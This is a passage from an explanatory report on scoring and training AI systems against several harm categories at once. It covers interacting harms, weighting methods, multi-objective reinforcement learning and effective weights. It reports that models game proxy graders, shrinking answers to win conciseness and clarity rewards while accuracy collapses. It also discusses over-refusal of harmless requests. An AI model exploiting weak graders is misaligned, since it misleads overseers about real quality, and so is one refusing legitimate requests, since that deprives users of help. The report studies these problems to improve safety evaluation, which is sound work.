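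The lottery test measures this coefficient. A 50% chance of both failures has an expected harm of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the certainty of exactly one. The difference, 0.2, is half the coefficient. *A Good Sign for Multivariate Risk Taking* (Eeckhoudt, Rey and Schlesinger, 2006) extends the idea to quantities that vary by degrees, such as wealth and health. A person's choice between simple lotteries reveals the sign of the cross-derivative, the rate at which the value of a little more of one quantity changes as the other increases.

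Rankings of known outcomes cannot reveal $K$ when there are only two harms. The formula can be rearranged as

$$1 + KU = (1 + K k_1 u_1)(1 + K k_2 u_2)$$

and the logarithm of the right-hand side is a sum of one term for each harm. When $K$ is positive, this sum rises and falls with $U$, so it puts all outcomes in the same order. A tester who asks experts only to rank cases could conclude that the harms add when they actually make each other much worse.

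### Equal violation rates, unequal harm

The harms are the same as before, 0.3 for either failure alone and 1.0 for both together. System A fails on both privacy and hate in the same 10% of conversations. System B fails on privacy in 10% of conversations and on hate in a different 10%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation rate | 10% | 10% |
| Hate violation rate | 10% | 10% |
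| Conversations with both failures | 10% | 0% |
| Conversations with exactly one failure | 0% | 20% |
| Expected harm per conversation | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A and B have the same weighted sum of the two violation rates, whatever the weights, yet A does two thirds more harm. Counting the conversations with at least one violation would be even worse, because it makes A look better, at 10% against 20% for B.

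If $p$ and $q$ are the two violation rates and $r$ is the share of conversations with both failures, expected harm is

$$0.3p + 0.3q + 0.4r$$

A weighted sum of violation rates leaves out $r$. With both rates at 10%, $r$ can be anything from 0 to 10%, and A and B are the two extremes. Lower violation rates shrink the absolute error but not the ratio between the highest and lowest possible expected harm. With both rates at 1%, expected harm can still range from 0.006 to 0.010.

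Leaving out joint failures can reverse the ranking even when one system is better in every category. Suppose A's developer reduces its failures from 10% to 8% of conversations, with both failures still occurring together each time. A now has a lower violation rate than B on both privacy and hate, so it gets a better weighted score with any positive weights. But its expected harm is 0.08, compared with B's 0.06. A system that scores better in every category is guaranteed to cause less harm only if the scores include everything that matters, and these scores don't include joint failures.

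Two harms can also interact so that their combined harm is less than their sum. An insult aimed at someone's religion may count as both hate and harassment, although the victim suffers one injury. If either label alone means 0.3 units of harm and both together also mean 0.3, a system like A does 0.03 units of harm per conversation and a system like B does 0.06. The tester needs to know at least the sign of the interaction to say which system is safer.

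To estimate $r$, a tester has to grade each response in every category, as the annotators in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* did for four kinds of harm. A tester can't estimate $r$ from a scorecard that counts each response in only one category.

### How people respond to the test

Experiments with consumer goods suggest that many people fail the lottery test. In *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, Detlof von Winterfeldt (1976) offered people even-chance gambles for bundles of gasoline and ground beef. They tended to prefer gambles with balanced outcomes to gambles with extreme ones, even when each amount of gasoline and each amount of beef had the same chance of occurring in both gambles. The pattern held whether they stated preferences, gave ratings or named cash equivalents, and regardless of the instructions. The data are harder to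 interpret because people also favoured whichever option they had earlier matched to a standard, which no traditional model of preferences explains.

Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, had already defined this dislike of extreme combinations and proved that no additive formula can express it. For harms, it means preferring one failure or the other to a gamble on both or neither, as in the example with a positive $K$. (The sign of $K$ flips for someone who scores safety instead of harm. With $g_1$ and $g_2$ equal to 1 when a failure is absent, the same example becomes $0.7g_1 + 0.7g_2 - 0.4g_1g_2$.)

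Additive formulas nevertheless predict people's choices well. In the studies without gambles that von Winterfeldt reviews, their correlations with people's overall judgements were usually above 0.8 and often above 0.9. In earlier experiments with apartments and used cars, people violated additivity, but additive models still predicted well. To explain this, he cites Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan, who argued in 1974 that a sum closely approximates many non-additive judgements if more of each good thing is always better and the judgements contain some error.

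This defence of adding is weaker than it sounds. Over the four possible outcomes in the privacy and hate example, the simple count of failures has a correlation of 0.96 with the true harm, yet it rates systems A and B as equal. The correlation is high because both measures increase with the number of failures. When two systems have similar violation rates, the comparison depends on the part of the harm that the sum leaves out.

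One mathematical argument for a plain sum assumes that utility has no upper or lower limit. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) shows that, under this assumption, its non-additive formulas make preferences over some objective reverse. In the two-harm formula, each extra unit of $u_1$ adds $k_1(1 + K k_2 u_2)$ to total harm. If $u_2$ could take any value, positive or negative, this amount would eventually change sign unless $K$ were zero, which would make the formula a plain sum. In the example, it changes sign at $u_2 = -0.75$. But a chatbot cannot produce less than no hate speech, so the argument does not rule out interaction between harms.

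### Weights as exchange rates

Even when harms do add, people often choose weights by asking a question like "How important is privacy compared with hate?", which has no definite answer until someone says how much of each. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, the number of points of one objective that make up for losing one point of another.

Rescaling scores changes the weights they need. Suppose privacy and hate failures are equally harmful, and the two topics are equally common in real use. Among the tested systems, privacy violation rates run from 2% to 22%, and hate violation rates run from 1% to 5%. The tester gives the worst system in each category a score of 0 and the best a score of 100. Going from 0 to 100 then lowers the privacy violation rate by 20 percentage points but the hate violation rate by 4, so the weight on privacy should be five times the weight on hate. Equal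 weights would treat one hate failure as if it were as bad as five privacy failures.

Adding another system with a hate violation rate of 21% makes both scales span 20 percentage points. The correct weights then become equal, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy or hate. Parnell and Trainor (2009) warn that many analysts assess weights from importance alone, although the weights also depend on how far each attribute varies.

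In swing weighting, the tester accounts for each category's range by valuing the full improvement from its worst level to its best. They imagine a system at the worst level in every category and pick the one category where that improvement would be most valuable. They give that improvement 100 points, score the others in proportion to their value, and divide each score by the total to get the weights.

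Testers can also use the method to check whether the harms add. In the privacy and hate example, removing either failure from a conversation with both reduces harm by 0.7 units, but adding either failure to a conversation with neither increases harm by only 0.3. If the harms add, a swing changes total harm by the same amount from any starting point. A tester who asks about the same swing from both starting points and gets different answers has therefore found an interaction.

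### Sums with room for interaction

The Choquet integral, named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, keeps much of the structure of a sum but assigns a weight to every group of categories. Let $\mu(G)$ be the harm when every category in group $G$ is at its worst and the others are harmless. When privacy harm $u_1$ is at least as large as hate harm $u_2$, the integral is

$$C = u_2\,\mu(\text{privacy, hate}) + (u_1 - u_2)\,\mu(\text{privacy})$$

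Both harms are present up to the level $u_2$, so that part gets the pair's weight. Above $u_2$, only privacy harm is present. With group weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, the formula gives the right harm for each of the four possible conversations. If every group's weight equals the sum of its members' weights, the formula reduces to the ordinary weighted sum.

The result depends on whether the tester applies the formula before or after averaging. Applying it to each conversation and then averaging gives 0.10 for system A and 0.06 for system B. Applying it to the violation rates gives 0.10 for both, because the formula then treats the two kinds of failure as overlapping as much as they can. A more flexible formula cannot recover the information lost when the tester reports only category averages.

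The Choquet integral requires more judgements than a weighted sum. With $n$ categories and weights that sum to 1, a weighted sum needs $n - 1$ independent numbers, while the Choquet integral needs $2^n - 2$ after the weight of the full group is fixed at 1. For eight categories that is 254 numbers instead of 7, and for the 13 categories in some of OpenAI's cards it is 8,190 instead of 12. Allowing interactions only between pairs of categories reduces the Choquet integral's counts to 35 and 90.

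Keeney's approach is cheaper. Its multiplicative version for many harms needs one number per category, and a single $K$ then follows from

$$1 + K = (1 + K k_1)(1 + K k_2) \cdots (1 + K k_n)$$

However, using one $K$ for all pairs means every pair of harms interacts in the same direction, so it cannot describe a scorecard on which privacy failures make hate more dangerous while the hate and harassment scores mostly count the same harm twice.

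### The best case for a plain sum

The strongest defence of adding applies when failures harm different people and each failure does a fixed amount of harm. Let $f_i$ be the share of real conversations that raise topic $i$, $v_i$ the violation rate in those conversations, and $h_i$ the harm of one failure. Expected harm per conversation is

$$f_1 h_1 v_1 + f_2 h_2 v_2 + \dots + f_n h_n v_n$$

This is a weighted sum of violation rates, with weights $f_i h_i$. It is exact even if failures in different categories tend to occur together, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Co-occurrence matters only when it changes how bad the harms are.

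Under these conditions, it is correct to let gains in one category compensate for losses in another. Suppose that out of a million conversations, 10,000 involve personal data and 1,000 involve self-harm, and that a self-harm failure is ten times as bad as a privacy failure. One percentage point in the privacy failure rate is 100 failures of 1 unit of harm each, and one point in the self-harm failure rate is 10 failures of 10 units each, so the two rates should have equal weights. An update that lowers the privacy failure rate by three points and raises the self-harm failure rate by one prevents 300 units of harm and causes 100. A rule that forbids any category from getting worse would block the update, resulting in 200 more units of harm.

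The conclusion depends on the weights being accurate. If a self-harm failure is instead a hundred times as bad, the same update causes 1,000 units of harm and prevents 300. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth mentions an unweighted sum as one proxy people use when they don't know the true weights. An equal-weight average of violation rates measures expected harm only if the categories have equal values of $f_i h_i$.

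Adding up the harms also requires the ethical assumption that a gain to some people can cancel a loss to others, because the people spared a privacy failure are not the people who receive dangerous advice about self-harm. Neth points out that using a single measure of value for different people's well-being presupposes a way to compare one person's well-being with another's. Someone who gives priority to the worst off could accept every estimate of harm and still reject the update.

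The sum must also include every term. Neth discusses an example where the true value is $x + y$, say happiness plus beauty, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. At (3, 3) the value is 6. Someone who can measure only happiness, and maximises it, ends up near (4.25, 0), where the value is 4.25. Maximising this score did damage even though adding was the right rule, because the score left out beauty.

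### Which harm categories plausibly add

No one seems to have published a lottery test on the categories of an AI safety scorecard, so for now the argument for adding the category scores is based on how each harm comes about.

Adding harms is most plausible when the failures affect unconnected people. If a chatbot discloses one person's medical history and gives another person unsafe advice about self-harm, neither failure obviously makes the other worse. The total harm is then close to the sum of the two harms, even if the same weakness in the model caused both failures.

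The assumption that separate harms add up is least plausible when two failures reach the same person, as with the leaked address and the incitement. Emotional reliance and self-harm probably interact too, since a user who depends on a chatbot may be more likely to follow its advice. This interaction can build up over weeks, with the reliance developing in some conversations and the dangerous advice coming in others. Even a tester who graded every response in every category would miss it without following individual users.

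For some harms, the assumption fails within a single category. Dangerous technical information may be useless until someone has several pieces of it, so the first failures do little harm and a later one does a great deal. Once all the information is public, another disclosure adds almost no harm. Total harm in that category is therefore not proportional to the violation rate, so no fixed weight per percentage point can be right at every stage.

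A tester with eight categories has 28 pairs to consider, but many of them probably need no interaction term. The tester could reasonably start with a plain sum, look for pairs of failures that affect the same people, and ask experts the lottery question about those pairs. Each interaction the experts confirm adds one coefficient and one joint failure rate to measure, which is far less work than estimating 254 group weights.

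## Training experiments: optimising several objectives at once

The theorems about exact optima apply only if training finds the highest weighted sum. In practice, once the weights are chosen, developers change a model in many small steps and may stop well short of that point. Each step affects which objectives rise and fall along the way.

### One step of training

Reinforcement learning is a common way to train a language model on several objectives. The model answers the same prompt several times, and a program or another model gives each response a reward for each objective. A response's score is the weighted sum of its rewards. Training then makes the model more likely to give the responses with above-average scores and less likely to give the others.

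Suppose a model has two ways of answering a maths question and uses each half the time. One answer is correct but long and untidy, so it scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for both conciseness and clarity. The other is short and clearly laid out but wrong, so it scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for both conciseness and clarity. If each objective has a weight of 1, the correct answer's total score is 1 and the wrong answer's is 2, so every training step makes the wrong answer more likely. With a step size of 0.1 (defined below), the wrong answer's probability rises from 50% to 52.5% after one step and passes 99% after 50. By then the average total score has risen from 1.5 to almost 2, and accuracy has fallen from 50% to less than 1%.

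The developer could reverse the decline by giving accuracy a weight above 2. A smaller increase, say from 1 to 1.5, would only slow it.

### The covariance law

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) derives a general rule from an idealised training step. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ before the step, $s(y)$ its score, and $\eta$ the step size. The step chooses new probabilities that maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the old ones. A larger $\eta$ means a smaller penalty. The solution multiplies each old probability $p(y)$ by $e^{\eta s(y)}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

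For small $\eta$, $e^{\eta s}$ is approximately $1 + \eta s$. Writing $\bar{s}$ for the average score, the new probabilities are then

$$p^{+}(y) \approx p(y)\,\bigl[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar{s})\bigr]$$

Let $r_m(y)$ be the reward for objective $m$. Multiplying both sides by $r_m(y)$ and adding up over all responses gives the change in the average reward:

$$\Delta_m \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\, r_m(y)\,(s(y) - \bar{s}) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

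The covariance of two quantities is positive when they tend to be above average together, and negative when one tends to be above average while the other is below. Because the score is a weighted sum of rewards, its covariance with $r_m$ splits into one term per objective:

$$\Delta_m \approx \eta \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

With many prompts, the change is this quantity averaged over them. An objective improves when the responses that score well overall also tend to do well on that objective. In the maths example, the covariance between accuracy and the score is −0.25, so the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.025 in the first step, from 50% to 47.5%.

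The law also explains why a rising total is a poor guide to the separate objectives. Multiplying each $\Delta_m$ by its weight and adding them gives $\eta$ times the variance of the score, which is never negative. A small enough step therefore raises the weighted total whenever some responses score higher than others, even if some objectives get worse.

These covariances compare one model's responses to the same prompt. A table of finished systems from different companies cannot supply them.

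### An example with three objectives

Suppose a chatbot has separate rewards for privacy, hate and self-harm, with higher rewards for safer behaviour. Each reward has a variance of 1. The covariance is −0.6 between privacy and hate, 0.2 between privacy and self-harm, and 0.1 between hate and self-harm. The table gives the change in each objective after one small step, in units of $\eta$.

| Weights (privacy, hate, self-harm) | Privacy | Hate | Self-harm | Unweighted total |
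|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| (2, 1, 1) | +1.6 | −0.1 | +1.5 | +3.0 |

With equal weights, the hate score changes by $-0.6 + 1 + 0.1 = 0.5$. Doubling the privacy weight makes the change $2 \times (-0.6) + 1 + 0.1 = -0.1$. The hate score then gets worse even though its own weight is the same, while the gain in the unweighted total grows from 2.4 to 3.0. The hate score starts to decline once the privacy weight passes 11/6, about 1.83.

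The gain in the second row is larger partly because its weights sum to 4, compared with 3 in the first, so the developer takes a bigger step. If both sets of weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the total rises by 0.8 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. The hate score still falls in the second case and the total still rises, because rescaling the weights cannot change the sign of any entry.

The first row would be impossible at an exact optimum, because no available change could improve all three objectives. Here the model is still short of the optimum, and some of its responses are better than others on all three. As training makes those responses common, the covariances change. Lu and Jiang point out that this can cause an objective to rise early in training and fall later.

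### Normalising the rewards

Under the covariance law, rewards that vary more have more influence. Suppose half of a model's responses to a prompt fail on privacy, 1% fail on hate, and the two failures are unrelated. The variances are 0.25 and about 0.01, so with equal weights, the first training step reduces privacy failures about 25 times as much as hate failures.

Many developers normalise scores during training by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO, a widely used training method, does this after adding up the rewards. GDPO, a 2026 method, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, as Lu and Jiang describe it. Dividing a reward by its standard deviation is equivalent to dividing its weight by that number. In the example, separate normalisation would in effect give hate about five times the weight of privacy, even though the developer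 set equal weights. This ratio also varies from prompt to prompt because the standard deviations do.

The order of the two operations also affects how much credit a response gets for winning on several objectives. Suppose that on one prompt, response B beats response A on privacy only, while on another prompt B beats A on both privacy and hate. With rewards of 0 and 1, the totals for A and B are 0 and 1 on the first prompt and 0 and 2 on the second. Normalising the totals gives −1 and +1 in both cases, so B gets no extra credit for winning on two objectives. Normalising each reward before summing gives −1 and +1 on the first prompt, but −2 and +2 on the second.

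Normalising each reward separately prevents one from dominating merely because it varies more, but it cannot remove negative covariance between rewards. The three rewards in the table above already have equal variances, and the hate score still falls when the privacy weight doubles.

### Accuracy falls as answers get shorter

In their main experiment, Lu and Jiang trained three small models from Alibaba's Qwen family of language models on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. Each response received separate scores of 0 or 1 for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. The paper is a preprint and its objectives are not harm categories, so the results show how training on a weighted sum can behave, but not that any two harms conflict.

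They trained each model in ten ways, using nine existing methods and one of their own. The simplest method gives each objective a fixed, equal weight. Some of the others adjust the weights during training, and some compute a separate update for each objective and then combine the updates.

Lu and Jiang count a run as showing cross-objective interference when one objective falls from its peak while another improves, and the fall exceeds both the noise between steps and 15% of the objective's range. By this definition, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, 18 of them with one of the two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy was always the objective that fell. When they repeated the experiment with GRPO, which also limits how far one update can move the model, 21 of the 30 runs showed interference, and all but one of those used a Qwen2.5 model.

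On the Qwen2.5 base model, equal-weight training shortened the average response from 989 tokens (words or parts of words) to 113. Clarity rose to 0.99, while accuracy peaked at 0.50 and then fell to 0.36. The conciseness reward probably contributed. A response counts as concise if it is shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the standard gets stricter as responses get shorter. Clarity is easy to satisfy in a short answer, because the program only checks for a marked final answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as the words "first" and "then".

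Accuracy might have fallen anyway, since reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective. Lu and Jiang checked this by training the same model on each objective alone. When trained only on accuracy, the model finished with an accuracy of 0.535, which was 0.059 below its peak. With all three objectives, accuracy fell by 0.141, so most of that fall came from combining them. Training only for conciseness produced responses of about two tokens, none of them correct.

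A common test for conflict between objectives would not have detected the problem. The test compares the updates that each objective would produce on its own and flags pairs that point in opposite directions. On these models, most pairs pointed in slightly similar or unrelated directions.

### Worse than what?

Whether an objective has become worse depends on what it is compared with. The table shows four results from equal-weight training of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters.

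| Task and objective | Start | Peak | End | Other changes during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, accuracy | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.359 | Clarity rose from 0.03 to 0.99 |
| School maths, accuracy | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.848 | Clarity rose from 0.06 to 1.00 |
| Programming, share of programs that pass | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.424 | Programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens |
| News summaries, coverage | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.054 | Faithfulness rose from 0.16 to 0.79 |

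The competition maths result counts as interference because accuracy fell well below its peak, even though the trained model is still far more accurate than the one Lu and Jiang started with. A developer would conclude that training did no harm overall, but would still want to stop earlier or change the weights. In school maths, accuracy improved less than clarity and slipped a little at the end, which counts as unequal improvement rather than interference.

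The last two rows are worse by either comparison. In the news task, coverage is the share of a reference summary's wording that the model's summary includes, and faithfulness is the share of the model's wording that appears in the reference. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. A summary that short can easily score high on faithfulness, because all its words may appear in the reference, but it leaves out nearly everything else in the reference.

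The same caution applies to safety training. Suppose the privacy score rises from 80% safe to 90% and the hate score rises from 90% to 91%. Training has improved privacy more than hate, but it hasn't made hate worse. If the hate score instead falls to 88%, the model is less safe for users on hate than it was before training. In a third case, the hate score rises to 91% but would have reached 95% in a run without the privacy reward, so privacy training held it back. Results from before and after training are enough to distinguish the first two cases, but not to detect the third.

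### How well the law predicts these declines

The covariance law passed one test. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as limits on length, Lu and Jiang trained a model for instruction following, helpfulness and conciseness. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of the training prompts, by far the largest share of the three. It ended 0.04 below where it started, while instruction following gained 0.19. (The decline is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.03.)

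The law did worse on the largest declines. The programming and news scores fell from the start of training, although their average covariances with the combined score were positive. Lu and Jiang say this is because the law describes a single small step and cannot predict the result of hundreds of steps. The idealised step also lets the probabilities for each prompt change independently. In a real network, all prompts share the same parameters, so learning to answer one question briefly may shorten the answers to others.

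A comparison of fixed weights on IFEval gives more direct evidence that training does not behave like an exact optimiser:

| Weights (helpfulness, instructions, conciseness) | Helpfulness | Instructions | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |

The conciseness score rises as the weight on conciseness falls from 0.33 to 0.20. This is surprising because Lu and Jiang measured helpfulness by word count, up to 150 words, so the helpfulness objective rewards longer answers while the conciseness objective rewards shorter ones. The scoring method may partly explain the rise, because each run's conciseness score is relative to its own earlier responses.

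Training with equal weights (the top row) also failed to produce the highest plain average of the three scores. That average was 0.77, compared with 0.85 after training with the weights in the bottom row. The runs use slightly different scales for conciseness, but the conciseness scores would have to be off by about 0.2 to account for the gap. So a developer who wants the highest plain average shouldn't assume that training with equal weights will find it. It is safer to train with several sets of weights and compare the finished models using the weights that express the developer's priorities.

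### Weights that change during training

Covariances change as the model learns, so a fixed weight that protects an objective early on may not protect it later. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, adjusts the weights during training. At each step, it estimates the covariance between each objective's reward and how strongly the update favours each response. If a running average of this covariance falls below a target, COVER raises the objective's weight by an amount that depends on the shortfall. It never lowers a weight, although raising one reduces the others' shares of the total.

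On competition maths with the Qwen2.5 base model, the best setting reduced the fall in accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness dropped from 0.959 to 0.859. In the programming task, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but conciseness also dropped. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that in such cases the method protects one objective but worsens another.

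The maths result is weaker evidence for adaptive weights than it seems. It needed a covariance target of 0.40, when the usual values were between 0.05 and 0.16. Training never reached the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, from a third of the total to 74%. With targets of 0.15 or less, it did no better than fixed equal weights. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from giving accuracy more weight, which could be tested by comparing COVER with fixed weights that favour accuracy just as much. Lu and Jiang ran a comparison of this kind on IFEval, where COVER scored 0.714 on instruction following and fixed weights set to COVER's averages scored 0.676. But equal weights scored 0.693, with a standard deviation of 0.039 between runs, so COVER's advantage over them could be noise.

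Raising a weight also takes time to work. News coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten training steps, when COVER had raised coverage's share of the weights only from 33% to 35%. By the end the share was 68%, but coverage had fallen to 0.053, about the same as without COVER. On a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell more on average with a target of 0.40 than with equal weights, and the results varied widely between runs.

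Changing the weight on an objective can't help if all responses earn the same reward on it, because a constant has zero covariance with any other quantity. Lu and Jiang encountered this problem when they trained a model on a safety dataset. Their harmlessness reward came from a classifier of toxic language, and the model scored 0.999 before training began. COVER raised the harmlessness weight at every step, to nearly seven times its starting value, and the score stayed at 0.999. The classifier detected rude or hateful wording and could miss a politely worded answer to a dangerous request. A developer in this position needs harder prompts or a better grader.

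### Objectives that help each other

Training on one objective can also improve another. When Lu and Jiang trained the Qwen2.5 base model for accuracy alone, clarity rose from 0.03 to 0.89, presumably because working through a problem in steps helps the model solve it. Training for clarity alone improved accuracy less reliably. Accuracy rose from 0.02 to an average of about 0.42 early on, but ended at 0.13.

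The effect of combining objectives also varied greatly between models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved accuracy, clarity and response length together, though the same procedure produced interference on the Qwen2.5 models. Among larger models, Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on one set of problems and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another, while Ministral-8B's fell from 0.74 to 0.51.

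Lu and Jiang offer a partial explanation based on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Let $V$ be the average score for a prompt, $V^*$ the best possible score, and $\nabla V$ the slope of $V$ as the model's parameters change. The condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla V \rVert^2 \ge \mu\,(V^* - V)$$

for some positive $\mu$. It means that the slope stays steep as long as the score is well below its best value, so training cannot get stuck on the way. Their formula for $\mu$ gives larger values to models that already produce the best response fairly often. A model that rarely does may stall at responses that satisfy only the easy objectives.

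This explanation is hard to check because calculating the terms in the formula takes too much compute for modern models. High initial accuracy is not enough to prevent a decline, since Ministral-8B began with higher accuracy than Qwen3-8B-Base and still got worse. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees progress only on the combined score.

When developers train a safer chatbot, weights that worked well on the last model may cause interference on the next. Developers need to test the weights again, even if the objectives, rewards and training procedure are the same.

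### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

The best-known trade-off in safety training is between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A model that refuses every request about explosives will turn away fireworks professionals as well as bomb-makers. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and training that rewards only refusals of harmful requests does not discourage it.

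The trade-off is severe if the model can only comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. A more cautious model would refuse more neutrally worded requests, including legitimate ones, while a less cautious model would give out more dangerous details.

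Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained models to use a third kind of response. In safe-completion training, the model may give general information while leaving out the dangerous details, or decline and suggest a safe alternative. One grader gives each response a safety score $s$ from 0 to 1, which depends on the severity of any violation, and another gives a helpfulness score $h$ from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

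$$r = h \times s$$

With an equally weighted sum, a fully helpful but clearly dangerous answer ($h = 1$, $s = 0$) would get the same reward as a safe but useless refusal ($h = 0$, $s = 1$). With the product, both get zero, and a safe, moderately helpful response gets more than either. A high score on one objective can still make up for some loss on the other. For example, a response with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$ gets 0.63, more than the 0.60 for a perfectly safe response with $h = 0.6$.

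To test the approach, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. One was trained to either comply or refuse, and the other to give safe completions. The models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT conversations, four times each, and another model graded the responses. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts whose intent was unclear and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful on all three kinds of prompt. The gain was small for harmless prompts but more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

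The large gain on malicious prompts may come partly from the model explaining its refusals, which safe-completion training explicitly rewards. The helpfulness scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to a response that offers safety information without helping with the task. The smaller gain on harmless requests is more relevant to over-refusal, because a model that refuses such a request gets the lowest mark.

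People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also judged the two models on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest. On 620 other prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless, the automated grader scored the two models as equally safe and the safe-completion model as about half a point more helpful.

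So the refusal model left room for improvement, at least on these measures, because OpenAI found a way to increase helpfulness without a measurable loss of overall safety. The product in the reward formula may explain only part of this improvement, since the safe-completion model also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning began. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that changed only the reward formula.

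The differences between OpenAI's production models are larger. GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts of unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. These models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the comparison is weaker evidence of the training method's effect.

### Side effects between safety behaviours

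Overall safety can hold steady while one category gets worse. Yuan and colleagues also divided their results into illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information. In the matched pair, safe-completion training maintained or improved safety in most combinations of category and intent. One of the larger gains was on malicious requests about hate, but safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe, because the safe-completion model's unsafe responses were generally less harmful than the refusal model's.

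The two models had nearly the same training apart from the safety method, so comparing them gives better evidence of a side effect than comparing successive releases would. But it is not evidence that hate and illicit behaviour conflict. The developer changed the whole method at once, and the decline may have come from letting the model say more about crime, with no connection to hate.

Representation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with a behaviour, such as refusing, and strengthen or weaken it while the model is running. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, tests how steering one safety behaviour affects the others. It covers nine aspects of safety, including refusal, bias and hallucination (making up false information). Its introduction states that interventions on one safety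 behaviour routinely affect others, and calls this "entanglement".

A simplified model shows why such side effects are hard to avoid. Suppose that two behaviours correspond to directions $u$ and $v$ in the model's internal activity, each of length 1, and that the strength of a behaviour is the amount of activity in its direction. Adding an amount $a$ of activity along $u$ strengthens the first behaviour by $a$ and changes the second by

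$$a\,(u \cdot v) = a \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the directions. Only perpendicular directions have no side effect. At an angle of 60 degrees, the second behaviour gets half the change of the first, and beyond 90 degrees it moves the other way. Real networks are more complicated, but the model makes clear that entanglement can help as well as harm. If the two behaviours are refusing privacy violations and refusing hate, a small angle between them is useful. If the second behaviour is refusing harmless questions, the same small angle produces over-refusal.

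*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. The safety-trained model was harder to misuse overall on its test, but resistance declined in some of the six harm categories, including cybercrime and illegal activities. Resistance improved most for harassment. The paper's text lists misinformation among the largest gains, but a figure caption lists it among the declines.

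Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the gains may have been unequal because the training data contained many more examples of some harms than of others. They cite research that found more than three times as much coverage for some categories as for others in safety datasets. A shortage of cybercrime examples could explain why the model would improve less on cybercrime, but not why its resistance fell below its original level. Something else in the training must have reduced it, such as a reward for being more helpful. A developer could test this by training again with equal numbers of examples in each category. If resistance to cybercrime still fell, the imbalance would not be the main cause.

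## Statistical studies: declared weights and actual influence

A scorecard compares finished systems, so a category can affect the ranking only if the systems score differently on it. If every chatbot responds safely to 99% of hate prompts, the hate category adds the same amount to every total, and changing its weight doesn't change the ranking. A category also has less influence if the systems that do well on it tend to do badly elsewhere, because the differences partly cancel. A category's influence therefore depends on its declared, or nominal, weight, the spread of its scores, and its correlations with the other categories.

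### Effective weights

The variance of the total $S = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$ measures how much the totals differ between systems. It has one term for each category and one for each ordered pair of categories:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} w_i w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j)$$

Every pair appears twice, so each of its two categories can take one of the terms. Category $i$ then accounts for $w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, S)$, and dividing by the whole variance gives its effective weight:

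$$e_i = \frac{w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

The effective weights always sum to 1. (The covariance law for training has a similar form, but its covariances compare one model's responses with each other, while these compare different systems.)

Differences in spread alone can make effective weights very different from nominal ones. Suppose privacy scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, hate scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the two are uncorrelated. With equal nominal weights, privacy has an effective weight of 25/26, or 96%, and hate has 4%. Testers can remove this effect by standardising (dividing each category's scores by their standard deviation), but this does not remove the effect of correlations.

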